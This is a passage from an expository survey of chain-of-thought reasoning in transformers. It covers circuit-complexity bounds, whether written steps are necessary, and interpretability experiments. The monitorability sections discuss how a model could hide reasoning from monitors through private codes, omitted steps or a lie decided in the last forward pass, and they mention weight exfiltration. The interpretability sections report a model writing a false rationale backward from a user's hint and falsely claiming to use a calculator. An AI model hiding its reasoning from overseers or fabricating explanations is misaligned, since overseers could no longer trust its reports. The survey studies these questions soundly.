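A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol determine the next state. An automaton with five states can track the ball, with the swaps as its symbols. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for any automaton, some transformer can simulate it on n symbols by writing n + 1 tokens, one for each new state and one for the final answer.

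Their construction closely follows what a person would do with the cups. The newest token gives the current state, attention fetches the next symbol, and a feed-forward network looks up the state that follows. The difficult part is fetching the right symbol, since the seventh written token has to find the seventh swap. From a count x, the network computes the vector (x, 1, −x, −1) and scales it to length one. For two counts q and k, the product of these vectors is

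φ(q) · φ(k) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

which equals 1 only when q = k. For 7 and 7 it is exactly 1, and for 7 and 6 it is about 0.9997. Because the scores are so close, the proof uses an idealised form of attention that gives all its weight to the best match. Real models use a softer version. The proof also changes the layer normalisation slightly.

The same method works for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. Each written token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The full tape is never written out, because attention can find a cell's contents by looking up the last token written when the machine was at that cell. So t tokens are enough to simulate t steps of the machine.

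In the other direction, an ordinary computer can imitate the transformer. Each forward pass compares the newest token with all the earlier ones, so writing t tokens takes roughly (n + t)² operations. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this gives

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

where TIME(t) is the class of problems a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, CoT(t) is the class a transformer can solve with about t written tokens, and ⊆ means "is contained in". If t may be any polynomial in n, both ends become P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Hence a transformer with polynomially many written steps recognises exactly the problems in P.

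| Tokens written for an input of length n | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | All finite automata, and nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P |

The result in the second row, from Li and colleagues, follows from counting the possible chains. If every token is a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens. A circuit can try them all at once, check which one the model would have written, and read off the answer. With log₂ n tokens there are n possible chains, which a circuit of manageable size can still check, but with n tokens there are 2ⁿ, and the circuit would be far too large.

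Li and colleagues also proved a version of the main result for circuits. A transformer of fixed depth can reproduce any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, one for the output of each gate. Suppose a circuit applies a NOT gate to its first input, then an AND gate to the result and its second input. For the inputs 0 and 1, the transformer writes "1" for the NOT gate and "1" for the AND gate. The vector for each position in the text encodes which gate comes next and which earlier values it needs. Once a value is written as a token, it is available at the bottom layer again, so the next gate can use it like part of the input. This construction needs a different network for each input length, while Merrill and Sabharwal's does not.

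This also fits a test by Wei and colleagues, in which the model wrote a row of dots as long as the missing chain of thought. The model did no better than when it answered directly. The dots gave it more forward passes, but they couldn't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer.

### Training with and without steps

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge this, and add that the limits on what a transformer can compute apply however it was trained. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch on four artificial problems.

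One was a harder version of the cups, in which each entry in the list may rearrange all five objects. Another was repeated squaring, which means squaring a number, keeping the remainder after division by a prime, and repeating the process with that remainder. Starting from 3, with the prime 11, this gives 9, 4, 5 and 3. A third was to work out the output of a given circuit. Researchers believe these three are inherently serial. The remaining problem was addition with remainders, which a network can do in parallel, as it can with the cups in a circle.

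Training on written steps could help a transformer in two ways. The model can use its own earlier results, and the intermediate answers give it more information during training. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues trained some models with "hints". These models had to predict the intermediate results at earlier positions in the list but never received those results as input. If the extra information were the main benefit, the hints should have helped about as much as written steps did.

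On the rearrangements, models without written steps mostly scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five answers, and only models with written steps did well. Written steps also helped on the other two serial problems, most of all in models with few layers. On addition with remainders, shallow models with hints could handle lists of reasonable length, though written steps still did better, especially on long lists. The scoring somewhat disadvantaged the models that wrote steps, because Li and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if the model predicted every token of the chain correctly.

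This is good evidence that feeding results back into the network matters in itself. But the networks were small, and each learned a single artificial task with a chain of thought that the researchers designed. A large model trained on most of the internet might have learned ways to do more in each pass.

### How many steps a problem needs

If TC0 and NC1 differ, a number of tokens proportional to log n is too few to track the ball, while n + 1 tokens are enough. The minimum is somewhere between the two. A model that could combine four swaps in one pass would need to write only every fourth position, so a chain of thought can be necessary even if it skips steps.

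In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) derived a sharper bound for a different puzzle. The input is a shuffled list of links that form two separate paths, with random labels on the points. The model must find which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given starting point. Mirtaheri and colleagues assumed that each written step can at most look up the neighbours of one point. Under that assumption, L − 1 lookups always suffice for paths of length L, while (L − 2)/2 or fewer do no better than a coin toss. For paths of length 20, these limits are 19 and 9 lookups.

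The weak point is the assumption about lookups, which is justified only informally. It rules out anything like the pairing method for the cups, where the network joins many short pieces at once, including ones it may not need. A real transformer may do some of this within its layers.

Their work also bears on the voting programs that some researchers see as the source of reasoning. A circuit can compute a polynomial number of chains in parallel if each has a fixed length regardless of the size of the puzzle. Taking a majority vote over their answers adds little more than a MAJORITY gate, so the whole system stays inside TC0. Assuming that TC0 does not contain every problem solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory, such a vote does hardly better than chance on large connection puzzles, which a single long chain can solve. In experiments with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1,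 there was a range in which shortening the chain slightly meant that many more votes were needed to compensate. This fits the view that the reasoning happens along the chain.

Other bounds on the number of steps depend on both the problem and the design of the network. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite Bavandpour and colleagues, who in 2025 derived the minimum number of steps that transformers with idealised "hard" attention need for a range of standard algorithmic problems. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) compares a lower bound for standard attention with an upper bound for a hybrid design, and states that results of this kind are sensitive to choices such as the type of attention and the numerical precision.

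### The argument from necessity

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, used these results to argue that reading chains of thought can make AI systems safer. Their group included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their argument concerns tasks that need more successive steps than the network has layers. Stored keys and values cannot feed into lower layers, so only a written token can bring a result back to the bottom of the network. A model that solves such a task must therefore have passed some of its intermediate results through the text.

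A network with 60 layers that writes 10,000 tokens runs 600,000 layers in total. But however many tokens it writes, it can run at most 60 layers in a row, each using the result of the one before, without passing a result through a written token.

The strongest reason to locate reasoning in the text is that a model may be unable to solve some problems without writing out the steps. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a mere propensity to write out steps that the model could have done silently. Further training could remove the propensity, but where writing is necessary, a model that stopped writing would also stop solving the problem. The researchers think that many of the most dangerous things an AI system could do, such as secretly copying its own weights to another computer, would require long planning, and that some of this planning would have to appear in the chain of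 thought.

They add a second claim, that people can by default understand what the model writes, and call the two claims together the "externalized reasoning property". The theorems support only the claim about necessity.

### Tokens that carry information

In the cups example, the model could write "river" for place 1, "lamp" for place 2 and so on, and the computation would work equally well. Every proof described above would still hold after such a change of labels. In the circuit construction, the chain of thought is a string of zeros and ones, and a reader who doesn't know the wiring would learn almost nothing from it. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could in principle use tokens that nobody can decode. They expect readable chains because models first learn from human text, which is a claim about training. They also warn that more reinforcement learning could weaken the influence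 of that text, and the mixture of English and Chinese in R1-Zero's chains was a mild case of drift away from ordinary human writing.

The text can also leave out things that matter. Suppose someone instructs the model to give a false answer whenever the ball ends at place 1. The model still has to track the ball, so it writes 5, 5, 2, 2, 4, 4, 3, 1. Deciding to lie takes only a step or two, which can easily fit into the last forward pass, and the model answers "2". The written places were necessary and correct, but they don't reveal the lie. Similarly, in the medical diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied, the chains left out the influence of the patient's sex.

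Korbak and colleagues write that even on a hard task, the visible part of the reasoning may look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the activations. So the argument from necessity supports the claim that a long computation passes through the text, but not that the text is a full account of it.

### Unproved assumptions

No one had proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, or even smaller than P, when Kolaitis and Sengupta surveyed the field in August 2026. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) also calls it a central open problem to prove that some explicit function needs more than polynomially many gates in circuits of this kind. If TC0 and NC1 are equal, a transformer of fixed depth could track the ball through a list of any length without writing anything, provided its vectors are wide enough.

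That would surprise most specialists, but AI systems have recently overturned one standard assumption in the field. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results about the difficulty of problems had assumed. The same companies also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P and NP differ, which supports long-standing beliefs about what is hard. Questions in complexity theory are now being settled in quick succession, so the status of TC0 could change soon.

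One part of the theory needs no conjecture. Li and colleagues showed that a transformer that answers at once falls inside AC0, which is TC0 without the MAJORITY gate, if the precision of its numbers doesn't grow with the input. AC0 circuits provably can't tell whether a long string contains an even number of ones, which is the same problem as tracking a ball between two cups when each entry in the list is either "swap" or "leave". A transformer of the same precision can solve this problem with written steps.

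So written steps provably add power in this setting. But Li and colleagues report that in practice a single-layer transformer could solve the even-or-odd problem. The theorem applies to inputs long enough to exhaust the fixed precision, and real inputs may never be that long.

### How hard is hard enough?

The other theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit and models that must always be right. A real model has a limited context window, and it can be useful if it is usually right. Kolaitis and Sengupta give a window of 256,000 tokens as an example. The pairing method would handle a list of 262,144 swaps in 18 rounds. If each round took two layers, 36 layers would be enough, and many large models have more than that. So for any list of swaps that such a model could read, a limited number of layers does not by itself force it to write out steps.

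The small transformers that Li and colleagues trained still failed without written steps. Some may have had too few layers for the pairing method, and others may not have learned it in training. A model that hasn't learned this shortcut does need to write out the steps, but that need comes from its weights, which better training could change.

Many everyday problems are far below the limit. The cafeteria question from Wei and colleagues takes only two operations, far fewer than a large model has layers, so the depth of the network probably doesn't explain why chains of thought helped so much with problems of that type. Perhaps the models had learned to solve such problems mainly from solutions with written steps. If so, the chain was useful to those particular models but not strictly necessary for solving the problems.

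For a given model, the argument from necessity therefore applies only above some level of difficulty. The theorems don't specify that level, so researchers have to find it by measuring what the model solves when it must answer immediately. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require writing as models learn to do more in their activations. The level also depends on the network's design. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it emits a token, so it can perform more steps in a row without writing them down.

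## The view that written steps are working memory, not an explanation

Even when a model has to write out steps, the steps only need to help it continue, not tell a reader how it reached the answer. Levy and colleagues base their account of chains of thought, called State over Tokens, on this difference. In computing, a state is the information a process needs to continue from where it stopped. They use "reasoning tokens" for the symbols in their role as a state, and "reasoning text" for the same symbols as an English speaker understands them.

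### A room with a whiteboard

Levy and colleagues imagine a person in a room with a problem written on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word, until the solution is on the board.

The person would probably write down intermediate results, but might do several sums mentally and write only the last. The notes might include abbreviations that the person would understand in the next interval but a visitor would not. A visitor who read the board as an explanation could easily misunderstand the person's reasoning, even though the board held everything the person needed.

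In the recursion for the sampling loop,

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

S corresponds to the whiteboard and M to one interval. Because M receives only S, Levy and colleagues conclude that only the tokens carry information from one forward pass to the next. They therefore find the name "scratchpad" misleading, since people who use scratch paper have their own memory too. They also distinguish a log, which records what happened, from a state, which contains only what the next step requires. Many different computations can lead to the same state.

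### The same numbers in two codes

Their main example is the Catalan numbers, which answer many counting problems, such as how many ways there are to arrange n pairs of matching brackets. Starting from C₀ = 1, each number comes from the earlier ones:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can generate it much as a language model generates text, by taking the numbers so far and appending the next. To get 42, it computes

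1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42

The program needs the earlier numbers to compute 42, but hardly anyone would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of the result, because the products and the addition are missing. The list also doesn't show which method the program used. It could have used a rule that needs only the previous number, multiplying 14 by 18 and dividing by 6. Levy and colleagues call it a misconception to treat such a record as complete. They add that a program could work out two numbers at a time and write only the second. In this case, it would write 1, 5, 42.

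The other misconception is that the symbols must mean the same to the model as to the reader. Suppose the program adds 10 to each number before writing it and subtracts 10 from each number it reads. It now writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, subtracts 10 from the last and correctly reports 42. A reader who takes the numerals literally misunderstands all of them. Levy and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might likewise encode something unrelated to reconsidering.

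These examples show what is possible, but a person designed both programs. There is good evidence that language models leave things out of their written steps, such as the influence of the patient's sex on the diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied. That evidence doesn't show that models use a private code, because a text can omit something important and still use every word in its ordinary sense.

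### Against "thoughts"

DeepSeek's paper on R1 drew attention to an "aha moment", in which the model wrote as if it had suddenly noticed something. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to this description and to calling the tokens before an answer "thoughts" or "reasoning traces". A person who says "aha" has usually just changed their mind. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the model has no internal state that could change like this, and that the next forward pass differs from the previous one only in having one more token in its input.

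This conclusion is premature. The model sampled "aha" from probabilities computed in a forward pass, and the word may have been likely because the model had detected a mistake in an earlier step. If so, the word would mark a real event in the computation, even if the model has no memory outside the text. Testing this would require examining the activations.

Kambhampati and colleagues' more general argument is stronger. Models learn from human writing, so they will produce phrases that people use while solving problems, whether or not those phrases serve the same purpose for the model. Training that rewards only the final answer does not require the steps to be valid. The paper cites models that solved mazes well after training on solution steps from other mazes. It argues that the tokens may have a meaning people can understand but need not, and that users shouldn't rely on it. It exempts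 an agent's calls to other software, which that software must be able to process.

Kambhampati and colleagues also report two studies with human readers. In one, R1's long, meandering chains were the best material for training other models, but readers rated them lowest for interpretability. A chain that is hard to read could still be an accurate record, though. In the other study, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they also saw the chain of thought or a summary of it. For this reason, Kambhampati and colleagues would base trust on checking the answer rather than on how sensible the steps look.

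### Do extra tokens only add computation?

A model runs another forward pass for each token it writes, so written steps may help because of the extra passes, and the content of the tokens may hardly matter. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) treats a version of this idea as a null hypothesis, that most gains come from additional serial computation in whatever form. Meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit on some tasks, which supports the idea, but the rows of dots that Wei and colleagues tried did not help.

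Extra tokens can give a model more parallel computation or more serial steps. If a model writes eight dots after the list of cup swaps, the network has eight more positions at which to work. But the dots are the same whatever the network computes, so software could add them to the prompt and process them all in parallel. They add no serial steps. When the model writes the ball's place after each swap, the next pass starts from the previous pass's result. To add serial steps, a token must vary with the intermediate result, so it must have some content that the model can use. Content must therefore matter on hard serial problems, although it could be in a private code.

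The length of a chain is also a poor measure of how much computation a problem needs. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a transformer that learned to solve complicated mazes by writing out the steps of a search algorithm. On an open grid with no walls, where the algorithm needs very little work, the model often wrote extremely long chains and sometimes filled its context window. The model was trained from scratch on one kind of maze and tested on another, so the result is weak evidence about when large reasoning models stop.

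Kambhampati and colleagues tentatively suggest a different role for the tokens, as an addition A to the task T that makes success more likely:

P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

This condition doesn't require A to make sense to a person. For example, some strings of gibberish make models ignore their safety training. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) makes the same suggestion and calls it speculative. An ordinary, valid argument would also meet the condition, so the condition describes what the tokens achieve without explaining how.

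### Notes outside the text

Later positions use the cache of stored keys and values as well as the tokens, so the claim that only tokens carry information forward needs a qualification. Levy and colleagues set the cache aside because an ordinary transformer could recompute it from the tokens.

But something can carry information even if one could recompute it. If the software always takes the most likely token, one could also recompute the entire chain of thought from the question, and nobody would conclude that the chain carries no information. Rebuilding the cache from the text takes one forward pass, since the network can process all the positions in parallel, while rebuilding a chain of 1,000 tokens from the question takes 1,000 passes in sequence. This difference is a good reason to call the tokens the state, but the whiteboard analogy omits that a transformer can still use unwritten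 results from earlier positions, whereas the person in the room loses every thought that didn't reach the board.

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, showed this with prompts that contained a rule and a fact. One rule let a customer cancel an order only if its status was "pending", so changing the status to "shipped" should change the decision from "cancel" to "deny". Li replaced the keys and values stored for the status word with those for the new status and left the rest of the cache unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, still made the old decision. When Li recomputed everything after the status word, the decision changed completely.

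The network had evidently worked out the decision while processing the prompt and stored it at later tokens, disproportionately punctuation marks and line breaks. In three models, replacing the eight most influential of these tokens produced 74–79% of the full effect, while replacing eight random ones produced at most 3.5%. To check that these tokens held more than a copy of the status, Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule to reverse the decision. Transferring the later keys and values carried over the entire reversed decision. A line break can therefore hold a conclusion that isn't written in the text. But when a model wrote a chain of thought before deciding, updating the status word alone was enough, because the model used the status again while writing.

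The same thing can happen with tokens that the model writes. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), editing the activations just before an answer changed it from 17 to 15, though the first digit was still 1. Restoring parts of the unedited cache brought back 17 with the written "1" held fixed. Placing parts of the edited cache in an unedited run was not enough to produce 15, so the effect was spread across the stored states.

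In these experiments, researchers changed the cache by hand. In normal use the tokens still determine the cache, but this isn't true of some newer software. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) presents agents that change their own active cache while the sequence of tokens stays the same, so the text is no longer the agent's whole state.

### Why the cache does not replace written steps

In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) call results in the cache "depth-frozen" because they cannot return to lower layers. If layer 40 of a 60-layer network computes a result, later positions can use it only in layers 41 to 60. A line of inference can span thousands of positions this way, but it must move up at least one layer each time it moves to a new position, so it eventually runs out of layers unless a sampled token takes it back to the bottom.

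Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something a person can interpret, such as a token of text. They count simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and for Google's Gemma 3 27B they obtain an upper bound of

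11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations, because attention can add up twice as many terms with one more round of additions in pairs. Most of these operations are small parts of a matrix multiplication, so the bound is far larger than the number of reasoning steps a person would recognise.

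The measure assumes that people can interpret the tokens. If a model wrote in a private code, the opaque path would run through the entire chain of thought and grow longer with every token. The limit also depends on the network's design. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that in some looped transformers, long reasoning could pass through a shared cache while the written tokens were arbitrary filler.

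### Fifteen bits

A token can also carry much less information than a hidden vector. A token from a vocabulary of 32,768 entries carries at most log₂ 32,768 = 15 bits. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares this with a vector of 2,560 16-bit numbers, which takes up 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as much.

This ratio exaggerates the difference, because a network is unlikely to give every pattern of bits a separate use. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) estimates the capacity of one vector as d × log₂ B, where d is the number of coordinates that effectively carry information and B is the number of distinguishable values for each. With four values per coordinate, a vector holds 200 bits if it has 100 such coordinates, but only 10 bits if it has five, which is less than a token does. Even this formula assumes that every combination of values can occur.

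Recording which of five cups a ball is under takes only about 2.3 bits, so one token is enough. A half-finished plan with many open alternatives may need far more. As Wang and colleagues point out, the model must then either use many tokens to describe its intermediate state or work it out again at each position. The limited capacity of each token makes it likely that written steps leave things out, but it isn't a reason to expect them to be in a private code.

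### Why words may keep their meaning

The same weights process the user's question and the model's own chain of thought. To use the code that adds 10, a model would have to treat "15" as fifteen in the question and as five in its chain. This would take extra machinery and gain the model nothing. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on human text may make such codes unlikely, because they would require more computation or depart from learned patterns.

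Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this influence a "natural language prior". Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* argues that a model has to use words roughly as people do to predict what people write. Shao and Cheng criticize chains of thought for only imitating human solutions, but if they are right, a "2" in the chain is probably used the same way as a "2" in a textbook.

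Korbak and colleagues warned that later training could weaken this tendency, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues think reinforcement learning has so far shaped chains of thought less than the initial training on text. Redwood Research is more worried about methods that would adjust the intermediate steps as continuous quantities, since small changes to a vector may not correspond to anything in human language. Sampling discrete tokens currently prevents such adjustments.

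The reply also addresses only what the words mean, not whether steps are missing. In the sequence 1, 5, 42, every number has its ordinary meaning, but half the sequence is missing. Levy and colleagues add that when tokens serve as both state and explanation, the two uses can conflict. "2" is enough to continue tracking the ball, but explaining why the ball is there would take more tokens.

### Telling the readings apart

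The eight swaps from the cup example suggest a test. The correct chain is 5, 5, 2, 2, 4, 4, 3, 1. An experimenter changes the third entry from 2 to 4 and lets the model continue. If the model uses "4" in its ordinary sense, the ball's next places are 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, so the model should answer 5 instead of 1. The readings make different predictions for this and two other changes:

| Change to the chain | Ordinary meaning | Private code | Only the number of tokens matters |
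|---|---|---|---|
| Third entry becomes 4 | Answers 5 | Answers 5 only by chance | Still answers 1 |
| Same places in different words | Still answers 1 | Often wrong | Still answers 1 |
| As many dots as there were tokens | Often wrong | Often wrong | Still answers 1 |

The test works only on lists that the model cannot solve without written steps, because a model that can track the ball without them could answer 1 every time. Li's results suggest that an experimenter who changes a written step should also recompute the keys and values stored for the text after it. Otherwise the model may follow the old conclusion, and the step will wrongly appear not to matter. To isolate the cache's contribution, the experimenter can exchange stored values while keeping the text fixed.

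*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* reports a large version of the rewording test. Another model paraphrased 10,000 correct chains that an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for mathematics problems. Training the base model on the paraphrases gave almost the same accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, as training it on the originals. In a separate test on a weaker base model, training the model to count to 3,000 before answering worked poorly. The paraphrase result is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording or layout, at least for that model and those problems. But a code that depended on the ideas in the text could have survived the paraphrase, and the trained model might have learned a reworded version of the original code. A stricter test would paraphrase each passage while the model is still solving the problem, so that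 it has to continue from the reworded text.

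## The view that reasoning happens in the hidden activations

A network has to compute any written step before writing it, and that computation happens in the hidden activations. Nobody disputes this for a single step. Some researchers go further and hold that a model solves the problem in its activations, and that the written steps are a partial and sometimes incorrect account of the solution.

### Three hypotheses

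When a model writes a longer chain of thought, the meaning of the text, the path of the model's activations and the amount of computation all change together. Wang bases a hypothesis on each.

| Hypothesis | What mainly carries the reasoning | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Hidden activations | Intermediate results often form before the text states them, and editing them changes the answer even if the text is incomplete or wrong |
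| H2 | The meaning of the written steps | Editing a step has more effect than a comparable edit to the activations, and the model settles on an answer only as the text reaches it |
| H0 | Additional computation in any form | Other ways of spending the same computation give most of the benefit |

Under H1, hidden activity counts as reasoning only when it carries intermediate results the task needs, such as "the state is Texas". The text can still be necessary, because a long path through the activations may need tokens between forward passes.

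Wang prefers H1 as a default partly because chains of thought often leave out what influenced the answer, which is a problem for H2. There is also evidence that activations can be used to predict whether an answer will be correct before the model writes it, and that steering a few hidden features can improve accuracy without a chain of thought. H0 explains why more computation helps, but not why those particular features matter. Wang adds that H0 is hard to test if its supporters can attribute any improvement to extra computation after the fact.

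Much of this evidence comes from experiments that change several factors at once, as Wang acknowledges. A fair comparison would need six conditions: an unmodified run, a meaningful edit to the text, a meaningful edit to the activations, a control for each edit that uses the same amount of computation but lacks the edit's content, and a run with only extra computation. Wang followed this logic in tests on three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, comparing the best method of each type using equal amounts of computation.

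| Task | Best type of method | Lead over the next best |
|---|---|---|
| School-level word problems (GSM8K-Platinum) | Editing activations | 1.9 points |
| Questions where a written plan controls which documents the system retrieves (HotpotQA) | Written steps | 2.3 points |
| Competition mathematics with search and a verifier (MATH) | Extra computation | 3.4 points |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | No clear winner | 0.6 points |

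On the word problems, disabling the activations that Wang had identified as carrying intermediate results lowered the score by 8.6 points more than a sham edit did. Corrupting these activations while preserving the text lowered it by 4.9 points more than corrupting the text while preserving the activations. On HotpotQA, corrupting the text lowered the score more, by 1.9 points.

These leads are small, and the experimental set-up explains some of the pattern. A system that retrieves documents according to a written plan can hardly do well when the plan is corrupt. Activations had the lead on problems that take only a few steps, which a model could plausibly solve without much writing, so the result is weak evidence about long chains of thought. Raising accuracy by editing activations shows that they can influence the answer, but it doesn't show that the unedited model does most of its reasoning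 there.

Wang says that experiments with equal computation would weaken or overturn the default view if they repeatedly showed either that edits to the text affect reasoning more than matched edits to the activations, or that extra computation alone recovers the gains that researchers now attribute to hidden states.

### How to trace a computation

To find an intermediate result such as "Texas" in the activations, researchers need a way to read them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed one at Anthropic. The individual units of a feed-forward network often respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for these networks, a "cross-layer transcoder", whose units are easier to interpret. They call these units features. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

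aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ Dᵏˡ aᵏ, summing over all layers k up to l

Here xˡ is the vector at layer l, aˡ lists how active each feature is, and E and D are matrices of learned weights. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training brings ŷˡ close to the output of the real feed-forward network and penalises having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it, so they would call it a "Texas" feature if most of those passages mention Texas.

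The substitute is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add an error term wherever its output differs from the real one. They also fix the attention weights at the values from the real run. The effect of one active feature s on a later feature t is then a simple product:

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where w is the strength of the connection between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has activity 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 2. A "capital" feature with activity 3 and a connection of 0.4 contributes 1.2, and an error term adds 0.3, for a total of 3.5. If the threshold is 2, the "Austin" feature is active. Without "Texas" the total would be 1.5, and it would be silent.

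An attribution graph maps these contributions from the tokens of the prompt, through the features, to the next token. The full graph can have millions of connections, so software removes those with little influence on the output, and researchers group features with similar roles. Because the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the real one. They test it by suppressing or activating features in the real model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

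### The state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or it could infer Texas from Dallas and then recall the capital of Texas.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" promoted "Austin". Consistent with the graph, suppressing the Dallas features in the real model weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin.

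Lindsey and colleagues found stronger evidence in a further experiment. They identified features for California by tracing the same question about Oakland, then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", though the prompt still said Dallas. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce this answer, so the network must contain a step that finds the capital of whichever state its activations represent.

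The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the original answer came partly from inference and partly from this shortcut. Some other swaps worked only when the researchers activated the new features more strongly, particularly when those features did not represent a US state. Even so, these results are good evidence that the model made a two-step inference within one forward pass, without writing down the intermediate result.

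### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can also add two-digit numbers without writing out steps. For 36 + 59, the graph showed several paths working in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to calculate that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 one might expect from 6 + 6. The graph therefore identifies parts that matter but doesn't fully predict their effects.

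The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995. Replacing it with a feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. So the network reuses one operation in different settings, as one would expect of a procedure but not of a stored answer.

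Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They found that it had used the same parallel paths to get the answer in this conversation, so its textbook explanation was plausible but did not describe how it had computed the answer. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned its actual method through training on the answers.

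But the explanation came after the answer, so it could not have helped to produce 95. If the model had written out the carrying first, it might have used those steps to reach the answer. The example shows that a model can describe its own computation wrongly, but not that the steps it writes before an answer are unfaithful.

### Working backward from a hint

In another example, the model wrote out steps before its answer. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model couldn't calculate this cosine directly, but the user had said they worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and got 4.

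The model wrote the cosine before the answer, but in the graph the computation ran from the suggested answer to the cosine. Features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated a feature for 4 / 5 = 0.8. Suppressing these features made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model consistently wrote a chain that ended at the new answer.

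On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model working from 64 to 8. The model kept giving the correct answer whatever the user suggested. In a third case, the model had no hint for the hard cosine and wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The graph showed no calculation, but the method could have missed one.

The cosine example supports H1 because the activations explain why the model wrote 0.8, while the text gives a false reason. But Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial, and they already suspected what they would find. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended to the hint, and the hidden part of the reasoning was only a single division.

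### A rhyme chosen in advance

The hidden result in the Dallas example affects the next token, but in a rhyming couplet a hidden result may have to last longer. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Anthropic's researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only near the end of that line.

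Suppressing "rabbit" at that point made the model write a line that led up to "habit" and ended with it. In 25 other poems, activating a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the line end with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break. This fits Li's finding that a line break can store a decision about a customer's order. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

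### Reading a variable and showing its use

Other researchers looked for such plans with probes. A linear probe is a small classifier that someone trains to predict a variable, such as the coming rhyme, from an activation vector h:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

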